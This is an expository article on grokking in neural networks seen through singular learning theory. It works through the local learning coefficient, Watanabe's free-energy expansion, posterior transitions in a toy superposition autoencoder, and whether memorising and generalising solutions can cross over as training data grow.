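# Grokking in singular learning theory: free energy and the local learning coefficient

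## Grokking, singular models and the local learning coefficient

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network answers its training examples correctly early in training but still fails on examples outside the training set. Much later, after more training on the same data, its accuracy on those other examples rises, often to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named the effect in *Grokking*.

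One explanation of grokking uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) compute the same function. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. It measures how fast the volume of nearly-as-good weights around a solution shrinks as the tolerance for error decreases, and it appears in Watanabe's formula for how probable a solution is after a given amount of data.

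### Grokking on modular addition

Most work on grokking uses tables of arithmetic. For example, a table might give the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. With p = 5, the entry for 3 and 4 is 2. The full table has p² entries. The experimenter trains a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on a random fraction of the entries and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 7 is next to 8.

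Power and colleagues used p = 97 and a range of operations. In their best-known run, they trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps, but there was very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000, and accuracy on the held-out half took close to a million steps to reach the same level. On another table, the products of permutations of five objects, the median time to generalise grew by 40–50% for each 1% of training data removed, in the range where the training set was 25–30% of the table. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. This dependence on the amount of data is one reason to look for an explanation in a theory whose main variable is sample size.

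For addition, the usual reference is Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums for p = 113. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, with about 3,830 sums for training and 8,939 for testing. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when it rose to nearly 100%. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, so the requirement does not hold for every set-up.

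Nanda and colleagues also worked out what the network computes once it generalises. It places each number on a circle, turning a into the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine for a + b, and the score of each candidate answer c is a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest at the right answer. A single frequency barely separates right from wrong answers, since with p = 113 some wrong answer always scores 0.998 of the maximum. The network therefore adds up the cosines for several frequencies, five in the main example, which all peak together only at the correct c. When they removed any one of the five, the loss (the network's penalty for wrong or unsure answers) rose sharply, and when they removed all the other frequencies it fell slightly.

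Weights that carry out this algorithm are a generalising solution. The same transformer can also fit the training sums with weights that only store the answers, a memorising solution, and it learns this one first. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, memorisation lasted until epoch 1,400. The Fourier mechanism then grew until epoch 9,400 while training loss and test loss stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the remains of the memorised answers disappeared and test loss dropped. The network therefore changed much more gradually inside than the test curve suggests.

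Training loss is close to zero in both solutions, so it does little to explain why one would replace the other. Singular learning theory gives each solution a second number, which depends on the shape of the loss near that solution.

### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model assigns a probability distribution over outputs to every setting w of its weights. Watanabe calls the model regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to a small change of the weights in each direction, so the second condition means that every small change of the weights changes the distribution. A model that fails either condition is singular.

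A single ReLU neuron is enough to make a network singular. A neuron with input weights w and output weight a contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the output for an input x. Multiplying w by any positive factor s and dividing a by s leaves this contribution unchanged, because max(0, sw·x) = s·max(0, w·x). The weights (sw, a/s) therefore form a curve through (w, a), and every point on it computes the same function. Since a small step along this curve doesn't change the output, the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue at (w, a). The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has 512 hidden neurons of this type, so if none of them is dead, it has at least 512 independent directions in weight space that leave the output unchanged.

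If rescaling were the only freedom, one could fix the scale of each neuron by convention and go back to ordinary statistics. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that rescaling is one of the boring, generic symmetries. The interesting freedoms exist only at some weights. When a = 0, the neuron contributes nothing and w can take any value. The same holds for a when w = 0. Where both are zero, one can change either freely, but not both at once, so the set of equivalent weights looks like two crossing lines instead of a smooth curve. Two solutions to the same task can differ in how much of this freedom they have, and λ measures the difference.

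### The local learning coefficient

Write L(w) for the population loss, the average loss over the whole distribution that the data come from, as opposed to the loss on one training set. Let w* be a local minimum of L. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a theorem of Watanabe's to this local setting. As ε goes to zero,

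V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

with a positive constant c, a positive rational number λ and a whole number m of at least 1. They call λ the local learning coefficient of w* and m its multiplicity. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes about λ further bits of information to single out the smaller region. A low λ means that good weights stay plentiful near w* even under a strict standard.

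Three small losses, each with its minimum of zero at the origin, show how the exponent arises.

For a single weight w with loss L = w², the loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2·ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

For L = w⁴, the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2·ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, it is 100 times as long as the interval for w².

The loss L = w₁²w₂² has two weights and is zero on both axes, which is the pattern of crossing lines from the neuron above. (A linear neuron with output abx, fitted to data whose true answer is always zero, has a loss proportional to a²b².) Keep both weights between −1 and 1 and write δ for √ε; the condition becomes |w₁w₂| < δ. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every w₂ qualifies as long as w₁ < δ, which gives an area of δ. For w₁ between δ and 1, w₂ must stay below δ/w₁, and integrating δ/w₁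 over that range gives δ·log(1/δ). The four quarters together have area

V(ε) = 4δ + 4δ·log(1/δ) = 4·ε^(1/2) + 2·ε^(1/2)·(−log ε).

For small ε, the last term is larger, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for a single weight with loss w², and the crossing of the two lines affects only the logarithm.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives a rule that covers all these cases. If the excess loss is a product of even powers, with weight j raised to the power 2k_j, each weight that appears gives a candidate value 1/(2k_j). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of weights that share this value. For the loss w₁²w₂², both candidates are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, an example that Lau and colleagues use, the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

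Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that, for any analytic loss (one given by a convergent power series), there are coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of powers, even though real losses don't start in that form. Changing to these coordinates stretches volume by the new variables raised to some powers h_j, and the candidates for λ become (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches volume by a factor of |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

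That last value is half the number of weights, as in every regular model, where λ = d/2 for d weights. Murfet gave Filan a simple singular example in which the model has ten weights but the loss is a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 8/2 = 4. Researchers can't find such squares by inspecting a network, so they estimate λ by sampling weights around a trained solution.

### Why λ is not curvature

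The coefficient λ differs from flatness, which researchers usually measure by the second derivatives of the loss at the minimum. The loss 100w² has a second derivative a hundred times that of w², but both have λ = 1/2. The interval for 100w² has length 0.2·ε^(1/2), so the greater curvature changes only the constant c. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at the origin, but their coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6.

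Curvature also depends on the choice of parameterization. Consider a neuron with input weight w, output weight a and loss (aw − 1)², which is zero wherever aw = 1. At a = w = 1, the second derivatives in the two directions add up to 4. At a = 10, w = 0.1, they add up to about 200, although the rescaling argument above shows that the neuron computes the same function. At both points, using u = aw − 1 as a coordinate turns the loss into u², so λ is 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that λ does not change under a smooth, invertible change of variables. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which cannot alter the exponent λ. The proof needs the limit ε → 0. They add that the volume V(ε) can change at any fixed ε, which matters because every measurement on a real network is made at a finite scale.

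λ depends on the model that represents a function, so a low λ does not mean that the function is simple in any absolute sense. The definition does not guarantee that a rule has a lower λ than a memorised list. Lau and colleagues built a one-weight model, w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity has λ = 1/2, so the lookup table is less complex by this measure. They call the example contrived, and suspect that the weights of real networks behave more like source code than like a setting that mixes two ready-made functions.

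### The posterior, the free energy and the expected error

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior density φ(w) over the weights and updates it on n training examples. With L_n(w) for the training loss, here the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct outputs, the updated density, or posterior, is

p(w | data) = exp(−n·L_n(w))·φ(w) / Z_n,

where Z_n is the integral of the numerator over all weights. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. One can also restrict the integral to a single region of weight space, as Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) do in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, and minus its logarithm is then the local free energy of that region. Low free energy means high probability. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 10, the posterior gives it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much mass.

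Watanabe's main theorem describes how the free energy grows with the data:

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a term of constant order,

where w₀ is a best setting of the weights. The volume formula makes the middle terms plausible. Weights with excess loss K enter the integral with a factor of roughly exp(−nK), so that those with K well above 1/n hardly count. What remains is the volume of the region with excess loss below 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm is λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n. For the loss w² the integral of exp(−nw²) is √(π/n) exactly, and minus its logarithm is ½·log n plus a constant, as it should be.

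The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the weights lie in a bounded, closed set, that the log-likelihood is analytic in the weights, and that the prior does not vanish at the solution. It also assumes a condition called relatively finite variance, which requires, among other things, that all the best weights define the same distribution. Watanabe shows that this condition holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and warns that the free energy can behave differently when a singular model cannot do so. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. For the local version, they also require that w* minimise the population loss on its region and that no equally good point nearby have a lower λ.

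Modular addition meets some of these conditions only roughly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) draws the training sums without replacement, as is usual in this work, so they are not strictly independent and n cannot exceed p².

The largest gap between theorem and experiment is probably the size of n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic, and Murfet conceded to Filan that unknown lower-order terms could keep a predicted effect from appearing in a real system. At 3,830 examples, log n is about 8.3 and log log n is about 2.1, which are not far apart, and the theorem does not specify the size of the constant-order term.

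From the same expansion comes a law for the error on new examples. It concerns the Bayes prediction, which averages the predictions of all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The expected loss of this prediction on a fresh example equals the expected free energy at n + 1 examples minus that at n. The linear terms leave L(w₀), and λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n is close to λ/n, so the expected loss is

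L(w₀) + λ/n,

up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n. If the model can represent the truth exactly, λ/n is the whole of the expected error. A coefficient of 100, to pick a round number, would mean an error of about 0.026 nats (units of natural-log loss) per example at n = 3,830, and half that with twice the data. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches this derivation by subtraction. It is only a sketch, since a small remainder in the free energy need not have small differences from one n to the next; Watanabe reaches the law by a separate argument about the shape of the posterior.

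The law makes the same assumptions as the theorem and describes an average over possible training sets. Its λ is the value at the most degenerate of the best solutions in the whole weight space. The law does not cover a single network trained by gradient descent, and Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the link between λ and generalisation holds for such a network.

Researchers have built on these results to explain grokking. They treat the memorising and generalising solutions as two regions of weight space, each with its own training loss and λ, and therefore its own local free energy. The central claim, as Cullen and colleagues state it, is that the generalising region has the lower λ, so if the two regions have comparable training loss, the posterior comes to favour the generalising one as the number of training examples grows. Grokking is a network's move from the memorising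 region to the generalising one while the training set stays fixed, and optimisation dynamics determine when it happens.

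## How a posterior switches between two solutions as data grow

The free energy formula gives each solution a curve in n, and the posterior moves from one solution to the other where their curves cross. Chen and colleagues worked out where this happens for a network small enough to calculate λ for its main solutions by hand, then checked the answer by sampling from the posterior.

### The critical sample size

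Divide the weight space into a finite number of regions, each containing a point w_α where the population loss is lowest within that region. The integral Z_n over all weights is the sum of the integrals over the regions, so in terms of the local free energies F_n(α),

F_n = −log Σ_α exp(−F_n(α)).

The posterior probability of region α is exp(−F_n(α)) divided by this same sum.

Watanabe's theorem applies to each region separately, provided that the model restricted to the region still meets its conditions. Write L_α for the loss at w_α and λ_α for the local learning coefficient there. Then

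F_n(α) ≈ n·L_α + λ_α·log n + c_α.

The last term, c_α, collects everything that grows more slowly than log n, including the log log n term and the effect of the prior. It is high for regions where the prior puts little mass. Chen and colleagues treat c_α as a constant.

A sum of exponentials is close to its largest term, so the total free energy is close to the lowest of the local ones:

F_n ≈ min over α of [n·L_α + λ_α·log n + c_α].

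*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) bounds the error of this step. With K regions, the exact value lies below the minimum by at most log K, which is 0.69 for two regions.

Now take two regions, α and β, where β has the lower loss and the higher λ. Let ΔL = L_α − L_β be the loss that β saves, and let Δλ = λ_β − λ_α and Δc = c_β − c_α be what it adds in the other two terms. The local free energies are equal when

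n·ΔL = Δλ·log n + Δc.

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only with log n, so region β eventually has more posterior mass, and α can have more only when n is small. If Δc is zero, the equation becomes n/log n = Δλ/ΔL. Since n/log n increases once n is above about 2.7, there is at most one crossing in that range. If β has a lower loss, a lower λ and a lower constant, there is no crossing and β has more posterior mass at every sample size.

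### A pentagon and a hexagon

Chen and colleagues tested this on the Toy Model of Superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and is trained to reproduce it. Their version compresses six numbers into two and outputs ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. Each input x has one non-zero entry, in a random position and with a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

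Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, and the network stores one of the six features along each arrow. In the good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon has six evenly spaced arrows of length 1.32 and represents all six features, with some interference between neighbours. The pentagon has five arrows of length 1.17, which interfere less, but the network outputs zero for the sixth feature. This omission adds 1/6 × 1/3, or about 0.056, to the loss, which is most of the pentagon's total of 0.069.

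For these two solutions, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 weights, but rotating all the arrows together does not change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow (two coordinates) and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the output. This removes three more directions, leaving 14, so λ = 7.

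With ΔL = 0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5, the ratio Δλ/ΔL is about 73, and solving n/log n = 73 gives a critical sample size of n ≈ 445. This estimate leaves out the constant terms c, which Chen and colleagues say are not well understood. They assume that the prior makes the main contribution to these terms. Their prior is a standard normal distribution on every weight, which adds half the squared length of the weight vector to c. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, so its constant is larger, at 6.38 compared with 3.62. Including the difference, Δc = 2.75, raises the critical sample size to 601.

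The table adds a variant of the pentagon in which the bias of the ignored feature is fixed at 1/12, so the network outputs a small positive value instead of zero. The last three columns show the local free energy calculated from the formula.

| Solution | λ | Loss | c | n = 300 | n = 601 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 | 64.2 | 89.7 | 120.7 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 | 70.7 | 95.2 | 124.1 |
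| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 | 69.3 | 89.7 | 113.3 |

At 300 examples, the pentagon's free energy is about 5 lower than the hexagon's, which gives posterior odds of roughly 170 to 1 in the pentagon's favor. At 1,000 examples, the hexagon's free energy is lower by about 7.4. The pentagon variant never has the lowest free energy, although its loss is lower than the plain pentagon's.

By the same approximation, doubling the prior's standard deviation would move the crossover earlier, to about 485 examples, and halving it would delay the crossover to about 1,040.

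### What posterior sampling found

Because the formula is asymptotic, Chen and colleagues also sampled the posterior directly with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard method that uses gradients to explore a distribution. They generated ten data sets for each sample size. On each data set, they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each chain, and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 sets of weights. They sorted these by the number of corners in the outline of the six arrows and by the number of positive biases.

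The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. Plots that group similar weights together confirmed that, above n = 400, samples with the right number of corners lay close to the known polygons. Below that, the posterior is more spread out and sorting samples by their number of corners is unreliable. The method also fails at large n. At n = 4,000, most chains started near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left it, so the share of hexagons depended mainly on where the chains started.

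They repeated the exercise with fewer features. With four features, the square reproduces every input perfectly, and it dominated the posterior at all sample sizes, as expected. With five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon as the sample size grew, which again matched the formula.

The estimate of 601 agrees with the observed range, but its calculation omits a factor of ½ from the loss. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), whose negative logarithm is half the squared error, but their loss and published values leave out the ½. With five features, for example, the square that ignores one of them has a published loss of 0.06667, which is the full squared error, 1/5 × 1/3. Restoring the ½ halves ΔL and raises the critical sample size from 445 to about 1,010 without constants. With the prior's constant, it rises from 601 to between 1,200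 and 1,320, depending on whether one adjusts the constant to the new scale.

According to the paper's appendix, the sampler used the likelihood with the ½, but the switch came at 600–700. Perhaps the code used the full squared error. If not, the close match is partly luck, which is possible because the constant omits sizeable terms. For instance, three extra directions in which the loss rises quadratically contribute −1.5·log 2π ≈ −2.76 to Δc, enough to cancel the prior's 2.75, and the curvatures in those directions also contribute. The experiment is good evidence that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at a moderate sample size, but weaker evidence that the formula can predict that size to within 10%.

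### Why the switch is first-order

Physicists call a transition between two distinct states first-order when both can coexist at the transition point, as ice and water do at 0 °C. The crossover between regions has this form. The minimum of the two crossing curves is continuous but has a kink where they meet. The slope of each curve is L_α + λ_α/n, which at n = 601 is 0.080 for the pentagon and 0.062 for the hexagon. This slope is also the expected loss of the Bayes prediction on a new example, so the formula implies that test loss falls by more than a fifth at the crossover. The λ of the leading region jumps from 7 to 8.5.

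As the data grow, posterior mass moves from one cluster of weights to another without passing through polygons halfway between the two. Near the critical sample size, both clusters hold a substantial share of the mass. Chen and colleagues found both pentagons and hexagons in their posterior samples, along with a much smaller number of pentagons with a positive bias.

With finite data, the kink is rounded. In the toy model, the formula gives odds of 10 to 1 for the pentagon at about 470 examples and 10 to 1 for the hexagon at about 730, so the change takes about 260 examples. How abrupt the change looks depends on the size of the differences in loss and λ.

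When two regions have equal training loss, the terms linear in n cancel, which isolates the effect of λ. The odds in favour of the region with the lower λ are then proportional to n^Δλ, where Δλ is the absolute difference between the two values of λ. If Δλ is 1.5, 1% more data multiplies the odds by 1.01^1.5, or about 1.015. If Δλ is 500, an illustrative value, the factor is 1.01^500, or about 145. A posterior split evenly between the regions would then put more than 99% of its mass on the one with the lower λ after a 1% increase in data.

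### Noise in the training loss

The posterior depends on the training loss, which varies from one training set to the next, but the analysis above treats the two losses as fixed numbers. Chen and colleagues often use the population loss instead of the training loss when they compare regions. For two fixed solutions, the difference in total training loss is n·ΔL plus a random error of typical size s·√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-example difference between the two losses.

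For the pentagon and the hexagon, the published arrow lengths and biases give an s of about 0.17 in squared error. At 600 examples, the random error is about 4, compared with a systematic difference of about 12. Near the crossover, each additional example changes the gap in free energy by only 0.018, so an error of 4 can move the switch in a single training set by more than 200 examples. This is a good reason to average over ten data sets, as Chen and colleagues did. The average curve will also be more gradual than the curve for any single data set.

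The noise matters more when the population losses are equal, because √n grows faster than log n. If the two solutions make different errors on individual examples, s·√n eventually exceeds Δλ·log n, and chance differences between training sets can then outweigh the difference in λ. The problem disappears if both solutions give the same predictions, because their losses are then equal on every example. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states that among weights that represent the true distribution exactly, the posterior share of those with the smallest λ grows with n.

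### Opposing staircases in training

Chen and colleagues looked for a pattern similar to the posterior's in ordinary training, where the weights change step by step while the set of examples stays fixed. They trained the six-feature autoencoder on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. They started the runs at a slightly disturbed square, intending to lead them past several solutions with high loss.

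In a typical run that changed shape, the loss stayed flat for a while, dropped suddenly, then flattened again. Each plateau matched a known polygon. One run went from a square with a loss of about 0.104 to the pentagon at 0.069. At every drop in loss the estimated λ jumped up, a pattern called "opposing staircases". Only a minority of the 30 random seeds produced any transition. A further 400 runs, which started from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100, settled on the same set of plateaus, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated λ. The estimates are rough. For some very degenerate squares they were negative, which a true λ cannot be, so their ordering is more reliable than their values.

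Based on these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves a network from region α to region β, there is also a critical sample size at which the posterior moves from α to β. The hypothesis does not include the converse, because two regions may be too far apart in weight space, or the barrier between them too high, for training to move from one to the other.

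If the constants are negligible, the hypothesis implies that a drop in loss must come with a rise in λ. In a run with several transitions, the decrease in loss per unit of added λ must also shrink from each transition to the next, provided the transitions occur in order of their critical sample sizes. This is because a crossing occurs where n/log n = Δλ/ΔL, so a later crossing needs a larger ratio. In all the observed transitions, λ did rise. When Chen and colleagues included the constants and plotted the free energies, most of the transitions had a crossing. The result was unclear for two moves between squares, because the crossing came at a very small n, where the formula is least reliable.

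This support is mostly indirect. For six features, sampling clearly confirmed only the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which never occurred in the training runs. The evidence that the transitions seen in training have Bayesian counterparts comes from the formula. Most of those transitions start from squares, where the loss is not analytic, so one of the formula's assumptions fails. Levine raises a related difficulty about plateaus in general. Many lie near saddle points, where the loss decreases in some directions and the volume that defines λ does not shrink to zero. He lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem, to be tried first on networks without nonlinearities.

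Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) later found opposing staircases in reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, they trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Its regret (the reward it missed compared with the best policy) fell sharply between these stages, while the estimated λ rose. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of the free energy formula for this setting, but they too describe the link between Bayesian transitions and SGD as conjectural. Murfet, a co-author of both papers, told Filan that there is not yet a rigorous argument for going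 from one to the other.

In each of these examples, λ rises as the loss falls. The formula requires this when n is large, because only a higher λ can then offset a lower loss. In a discussion of the toy model, Murfet said the only real obstruction to a Bayesian counterpart at large n is a failure of λ to rise. In the usual account of grokking, λ falls instead.

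## Whether the crossover fits memorising and generalising solutions

In the toy autoencoder, the solution that takes over as the data grow has a lower loss and a higher λ. But in the account of grokking, the generalising solution that takes over has a lower λ than the memorising one and about the same training loss. Cullen and colleagues say that this competition can produce a sharp switch at a critical sample size.

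Whether there is a switch, and in which direction, depends on the two training losses, the constants in the free energy, and how λ changes as the training set grows. Cullen and colleagues do not work through these cases. The outcome in each case follows by simple algebra from the approximation F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c for each region, so it is no more reliable than that approximation.

The generalising solution may not even have the lower λ, which is an assumption behind the rest of the argument. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for a network whose neurons square their input. At p = 53 with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas put the memorising λ between about 2,800 and 27,100. The generalising λ is about 79 times the effective width (the number of distinct, active neurons), or about 80,900 if the solution uses all 1,024. It is below the whole memorising range only if the effective width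 is 35 or less.

### Equal training loss

Suppose both solutions have the same training loss. The difference in free energy is then

F_mem − F_gen = (λ_mem − λ_gen)·log n − (c_gen − c_mem).

For large n the logarithm dominates and the generalising solution has the lower free energy, as the account of grokking requires. But if the constants are equal, it has the lower free energy at every n above 1, and there is no critical sample size at all. A crossing needs c_gen to be larger than c_mem. Setting the difference to zero gives its position:

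log n_c = (c_gen − c_mem) / (λ_mem − λ_gen).

The two solutions' training losses don't have to match exactly. If their values of λ differed by 100, for example, their λ log n terms would differ by 825 at n = 3,830, the number of training examples in the usual p = 113 set-up. Only a gap in training loss of more than 0.2 nats per example would outweigh that, and both solutions have a training loss close to zero.

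The constants therefore determine whether a crossing exists. In the calculation of Chen and colleagues, c is high for a region with little prior mass, and large weights raise it by half their squared length. Having many equivalent versions of a solution lowers c if they all count as one region. At p = 113, there are 56 usable frequencies and 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, which would lower c_gen by about 15.

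That is small compared with what a crossing requires. If the λs differ by 100, c_gen has to exceed c_mem by 691 for the crossing to occur at 1,000 examples. If weight norm alone supplied the difference, the squared length of the generalising weights would have to exceed that of the memorising weights by 1,382. The crossing point is also very sensitive to the constants, because the formula gives the logarithm of the sample size. Raising the difference in c by 10% moves the crossing from 1,000 examples to about 2,000. Since nobody has calculated these constants for modular addition, the equal-loss version of the theory predicts which solution has more mass at large enough sample sizes, but not the critical sample size.

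### A memorising solution that fits better

Wrong labels in the training set reverse the direction of the crossover seen in grokking. Suppose 1% of the answers in a p = 113 training set are random errors. A network that follows the rule, with its confidence set to match the error rate, has a training loss of about 0.103 nats per example. A network that memorises every label, including the wrong ones, can bring its training loss close to zero. The memorising solution then has the lower loss and the higher λ, like the hexagon in the autoencoder. With a difference in λ of 100 and equal constants, the two free energies cross near 8,800 examples. The generalising solution has more mass below that number, and the memorising solution has more above it.

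*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a transition in this direction. Each input to the network is a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The eight weights, called the task, stay the same within a sequence and come from a fixed list of M tasks.

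Two methods do this well. Ridge regression, a standard method for estimating such weights, treats every set of weights as possible, so it works equally well on tasks outside the list. The specialised method averages the M known tasks according to how well each fits the pairs. It has a lower loss than ridge regression on sequences made from the list and a higher loss on other tasks.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for many values of M. When M was between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. When M was 362 or more, the network reached ridge regression and stayed there. The measurements are consistent with a trade-off between loss and complexity (λ̂). As M grew, the specialised solution's advantage in loss shrank and its λ̂ rose, passing that of ridge regression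 near the value of M at which networks began to approach ridge regression before specialising. In the middle range, the general solution was therefore simpler but less accurate than the specialised one, and the network approached it first.

This supports the trade-off fairly well, with some gaps. Training steps stand in for n, a substitution that Carroll and colleagues say rests on a principle yet to be found. They had no direct estimate of λ̂ for a network only passing near ridge regression, so they used estimates from networks trained on many tasks. The λ̂ of the specialised solution unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32. The formula also implies that the specialised solution must always replace ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity or too little training as possible reasons but leave the question open.

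Their case also differs from wrong labels in an addition table because the M tasks are a real feature of the data. The specialised solution therefore has the lower loss on fresh sequences from the same source as well as on the training set. On grokking, Carroll and colleagues say that their trade-off does not cover a transition in which complexity falls. They add that the Bayesian framework can describe such a transition if the lower-order terms are included. Those terms involve the unknown constants of the equal-loss case.

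### Counting the errors on unseen sums

Replacing the training loss with the population loss doesn't affect the result for polygons, because those solutions don't depend on the training set, but it does for memorising weights. A network that had stored 30% of the p = 113 table and spread its guesses evenly over the 113 possible answers for the other sums would have a population loss of 0.7 × log 113, or about 3.3 nats per example. Confident wrong answers would make it higher. The generalising solution has a population loss near zero and, by assumption, the lower λ. Since it is better on both terms, it has more posterior mass at every sample size, ignoring the constants, so there is no crossover.

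The posterior contains only the training loss, so this calculation can't be right as it stands. But the equal-loss calculation has a problem too. Watanabe's theorem fixes a point w* that minimises the population loss within its region, then lets n grow. Weights that have memorised one training set are probably not such a point, since some small change to them would reduce their errors on other sums. They do no better than chance on new examples, so the network needs new weights to fit a larger training set. The memorising solution at 2,000 examples therefore differs from the one at 1,000, and there is no reason for the two to have the same λ.

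### A memorising λ that grows with the training set

Suppose that each stored example adds about one unit to λ, so that λ_mem ≈ n, while the rule has λ_gen ≈ kp for some constant k, however many examples there are. Sampling estimates on small networks roughly support both forms. With equal training losses and equal constants, the free energies are n·log n and kp·log n, and they cross at

n = kp.

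Below this number the memorising solution has the lower free energy, and above it the generalising solution does. Grokking requires this order, which doesn't depend on a favourable difference in the constants. The argument is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, not a published theorem.

The value of k depends on the architecture. Cullen and colleagues' estimates of λ for generalising networks rise linearly with p, and the slope is steeper for wider networks. The Fourier algorithm allows a rough estimate of k. For each frequency, the network stores a cosine and a sine for each of the p inputs and each of the p possible answers, which is 4p numbers. If each number is an independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically, one frequency contributes 2p to λ, so k = 2. Five frequencies would give k = 10 if their contributions add up.

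At p = 53, the full table has 2,809 entries. The crossing comes at 212 examples (8% of the table) when k = 4 and at 530 (19%) when k = 10. In general, it comes at a fraction k/p of the table, so it exists only if k is smaller than p.

The theorem describes what happens around one fixed solution as n goes to infinity, but here λ depends on n and the solution changes with every added example. The term c_mem is also no longer constant. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds −½·log 2π and a curvature term to it, so if the number of these directions grows in proportion to n, so does c_mem. It may then be almost as large as the n·log n term that the calculation keeps.

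The finite table is a further difficulty, because n cannot go to infinity with only p² distinct examples. At n = p², no sums are left unseen, and a stored table gives the same answers as the rule. Drawing examples with replacement would let n grow without limit, but λ_mem would stop growing once all p² distinct examples were in the sample, since there would be nothing new to store.

There is a way to avoid most of these problems. For any fixed region of weight space, the free energy at n + 1 examples minus that at n is exactly the loss of the region's averaged prediction on the new example. This holds for every n and for draws without replacement, because Z_{n+1}/Z_n is the average probability that the region's weights assign to the new answer. Now let the memorising region consist of all the weights that carry no information about unseen sums. Averaged over this region, the prediction for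 a new sum is uniform over the p answers, so each new example adds log p to the free energy. If the region also holds most of the prior, its free energy is close to n·log p. The crossing then solves

n·log p = kp·log n,

with the constants of the generalising solution still left out. The table compares the two versions for p = 53.

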